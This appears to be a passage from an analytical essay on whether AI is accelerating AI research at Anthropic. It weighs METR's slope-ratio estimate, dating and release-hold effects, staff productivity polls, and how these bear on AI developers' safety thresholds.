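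Several models in a row near the raised line are better evidence for that conclusion than any one of them. Even so, a doubled pace since June would have put Mythos 5.1 at about 166, which is within its interval of 158.2 to 169.0. In METR's tests before release, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up AI training on a limited budget. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI research, but thought that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

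In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The explanation that the jump was a one-off fitted the released models well. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it no longer fitted once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models in November and estimated a slope ratio of 1.9.

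## Evidence from inside a laboratory

The slope ratio of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic's data and researchers from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. It also held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

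Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The main evidence still public is a chart of AECI scores.

### Two slopes

Globaia, which took the slopes from METR's chart, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the evidence Anthropic removed, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

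That range should be wider than the statistical interval, as it is, because the interval assumes one way of doing the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable ways, the ratio varied from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9.

The ratio depends heavily on which models the fit includes. According to Infobae, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the earlier ratio of 1.7, which excluded the newest internal models. Those models scored high enough that adding them steepened the recent part of the line.

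Adding other developers' models has the opposite effect and lowers the ratio to 1.4. A small lead for a rival in autumn 2025 would be enough to do this. Suppose Anthropic was level with the industry's best model in March 2024, four points behind in October 2025 and in the lead a year later. Anthropic's own scores rise by 15 points a year in the first period and 29 in the second. The industry's best score ends the first period four points higher than Anthropic's, so it rises by about 17.5 points a year. It then rises by only 25 points in the second period because it starts from that higher score, which gives a ratio of 1.4.

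METR offers two readings of the lower figure, 1.4. If Anthropic really trailed in 2025, part of its recent growth was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the benchmarks overstated their lead, and 1.4 is too low. Either way, 1.4 describes the past year. If Anthropic leads now and keeps gaining 29 points a year, the industry's frontier will rise at least that fast.

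### Dating a model by the end of its training

An unreleased model has no release date, so an analyst has to plot it by another date, such as the month its training ended. The Indian Express gives that month for each of Anthropic's three newest models.

If a developer always waits three months between training a model and releasing it, using training dates instead of release dates moves every point three months earlier but doesn't change the slope. The slope changes only when the wait changes, as with the developer whose progress seemed to speed up when it cut its wait from twelve months to two.

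Mixing the two kinds of date is riskier. If an analyst uses release dates for public models and training dates for the newest internal ones, only the newest points shift earlier, so the line steepens at its end. If Anthropic's latest model would have needed two more months to reach the public, the 29 points gained since October 2025 would have taken fourteen months, which is 25 points a year and gives a ratio of 1.7 instead of 1.9. Two months of inconsistent dating could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between Anthropic's published ratio and METR's. Using training dates for every model avoids the problem.

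The forum user dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased entries on METR's chart share dates with public models, and infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, the chart has fewer independent observations than data points.

### When a developer holds models back

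A developer can also change the public growth rate just by delaying releases. Suppose a third imaginary developer, Cedar, has an internal model that scores 150 at the start of the year, and builds a new model each month that scores one point higher than the last. Cedar releases each new model until the end of March, then releases nothing while it works on safeguards. At the end of September it releases its latest model and resumes monthly releases.

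| Quarter | Best internal model at the end | Best released model at the end | Internal pace, points a year | Released pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 153 | 153 | 12 | 12 |
| April to June | 156 | 153 | 12 | 0 |
| July to September | 159 | 159 | 12 | 24 |
| October to December | 162 | 162 | 12 | 12 |

Anyone who follows only the releases sees progress stall and then surge. An analyst who measures at the end of September, with a breakpoint at the end of June, gets 6 points a year before the break and 24 after it. The slope ratio is 4, although Cedar's pace never changed. A straight line from March's score to September's would give the true pace, but nobody outside Cedar can draw it until the hold ends.

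In 2026, fifteen weeks passed between Anthropic staff's first use of Mythos Preview and the general release of a model of that class. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If internal models keep gaining 29 points a year, a three-month pause would hide about seven points of progress, which would then reach the public all at once. A flat public record in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that Anthropic's progress had slowed.

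Unlike delaying a release, delaying training can also hold back the internal curve. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to the essay that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason may be that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. If so, a chart of capability by training date will show a longer flat stretch, then a larger step, with nearly the same overall slope as before.

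### One step or a continuing acceleration

Two straight lines can show that progress sped up, but not whether it will speed up again. Globaia reports an objection from Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who discussed METR's findings in *SCHEME, SURA and that METR report*. They point out that a one-time step fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. The difference matters greatly for 2027, and the table converts each possibility into AECI points at the old rate of 15 a year.

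| What happened | Progress in 2027, in years at the old pace | AECI points |
|---|---|---|
| A jump raised the level once, and the old pace returned | 1 | 15 |
| The pace doubled once and now holds | 2 | 29 |
| Each gain speeds up the next | 4 to 5 | 60 to 75 |

The last row uses results from the AI Futures Project's model, as Globaia reports them.

The internal models are fairly good evidence against a single jump in level. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's 5.8 points would give a slope ratio of only about 1.4 after a year, and reaching the observed 1.9 would take about 14 points. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has rescored its models since estimating the 5.8, but the gap is large. The newest models also raised the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, when the effect of a single jump should have been fading.

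A smaller acceleration combined with a jump remains plausible. One of dprkay's fits includes a jump at Mythos Preview and allows ten weeks for the new model to affect research before the slope rises to 1.69 times its earlier value. Norman, Landes and Waterman also consider a case in which one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speedup is only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. In that case they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

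New scores will separate these possibilities slowly. Two forecasts that start at the same score and rise by 15 and 29 points a year will be eight points apart after seven months, which is about the width of the interval Anthropic gave for Mythos 5. Scores from several models would distinguish the forecasts sooner than a score from one model.

Distinguishing steady fast progress from accelerating progress is even harder. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

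### Missing evidence, a slow start and easy grading

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and outsiders cannot check much of what persuaded its staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

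The evidence Anthropic removed matters less for estimating the size of the acceleration than for explaining its cause. The public AECI ratio of 1.9 is already close to METR's overall judgement of 2, so a reader would reach a similar figure without the removed evidence. Readers have to trust METR much more on what caused the speedup and on future bottlenecks. Publishing the removed evidence might not settle those questions, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

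METR also disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The other was that METR could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

A slow starting period could also exaggerate the ratio. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, lists this among the main limitations. If Anthropic's normal pace was 21 points a year and its progress was unusually slow before October 2025, then 29 points a year is only 1.4 times normal. The objection is reasonable, but it changes only the comparison with the past. Anthropic's scores would still be rising by 29 points a year, which matters more for predicting next year's scores.

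The AECI also favours tasks whose answers a program or a language model can grade. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to messier ones. But METR also notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. It seems safest to treat the ratio as a measure of progress on checkable work, which includes much, but not all, AI research.

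Saturation adds to the uncertainty, as it did for Mythos Preview, because the later slope depends largely on the newest models. dprkay also suggests that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines, because people write harder tests in response to better models. That would make a gradual acceleration hard to see.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and calls this figure substantially uncertain. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. We get nearly the same number by assuming that the causes multiply and dividing a doubling between them:

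2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

The 80% describes the pace in October 2026, not the average over the year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's records of its own research, which Globaia summarises, support this. The company rated 378 kinds of work involved in making its models. In August 2025, AI mostly assisted. Claude was rated as leading the work if it did most of a task from a high-level request and a person approved the result. It led only 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% by August 2026, though it had fully automated none.

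This timing doesn't easily fit METR's chart, where the line steepens in October 2025, before AI was leading much of the work, and then stays straight while AI's role grows many times over. Perhaps some other cause started the acceleration and faded as AI's contribution grew. Or perhaps the pace has been rising all year, and the straight line averages over the change. dprkay leans towards the second explanation, guessing that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

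In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not involve help from AI. On the public ECI, the industry's pace doubled in 2024 mostly because OpenAI's did. Nobody credits coding agents with that speedup, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's pace rose by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration might be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arriving later than it did at OpenAI.

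The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI caused the bend. It explains October 2026 less well, because METR saw evidence about causes that nostalgebraist could not. Still, Anthropic's researchers do not all agree on the cause. Two of the eleven whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher favoured a different cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

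METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for a steeper line. But as dprkay points out, it may not rule out a jump from one unusually large model, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in uneven steps.

### Why a 12-fold productivity gain says little about pace

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

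METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings. The post considers this very unlikely. A researcher who finishes one coding task in a twelfth of the time could easily answer "12" without meaning that all their work goes 12 times as fast.

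Even so, a doubled pace of progress does require a large gain in productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
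2. Better methods require experiments as well as people. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace then takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The match only mildly supports either number, because changing the assumptions in the second step alone would change the result a great deal. The next table shows how much the conversion matters. It uses the formula from the Mythos Preview discussion, in which the speedup equals the productivity gain raised to a power e. Anthropic's April estimate implied an e of 0.19, Greenblatt's implied 0.40, and Cotra's tenfold productivity gain for a doubling in speed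 implies 0.30.

| True productivity gain | Speedup with Anthropic's e | Speedup with Cotra's e | Speedup with Greenblatt's e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 6× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.7× |

Even if the answer of 12 were exactly right, the pace could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 times normal. If staff overestimate their gains by a factor of four, the range is 1.2 to 1.6. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

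Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures quantity over quality. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. With the three values of e, doubling researchers' output would make progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

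### Safety thresholds that depend on pace

These estimates have practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic either observes or expects such a pace.

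In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in that judgement because its tests were beginning to saturate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

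By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks it already has. That is a reasonable reading, but Anthropic could still be below the threshold of 2, since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, not the average. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the current 29 would be only 1.6 times that rate. And if AI alone had to account for the doubling, the figure to compare with the threshold would be the AI Futures Project's 1.7. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

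The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a higher multiple and a fixed baseline. One way for a model to reach the highest level for AI self-improvement is to produce a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the public ECI and came out 120 days later. The same gain in a fifth of that time, 24 days, would be a pace of about 67 points a year.

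A calendar year is easier to identify as a baseline, but 2024 was not typical, because most of that year's gain on the ECI came from o1-mini and o1 in the last four months. Five times the rate of progress in the first half of 2024 would therefore be much easier to reach than five times the rate in the last few months.
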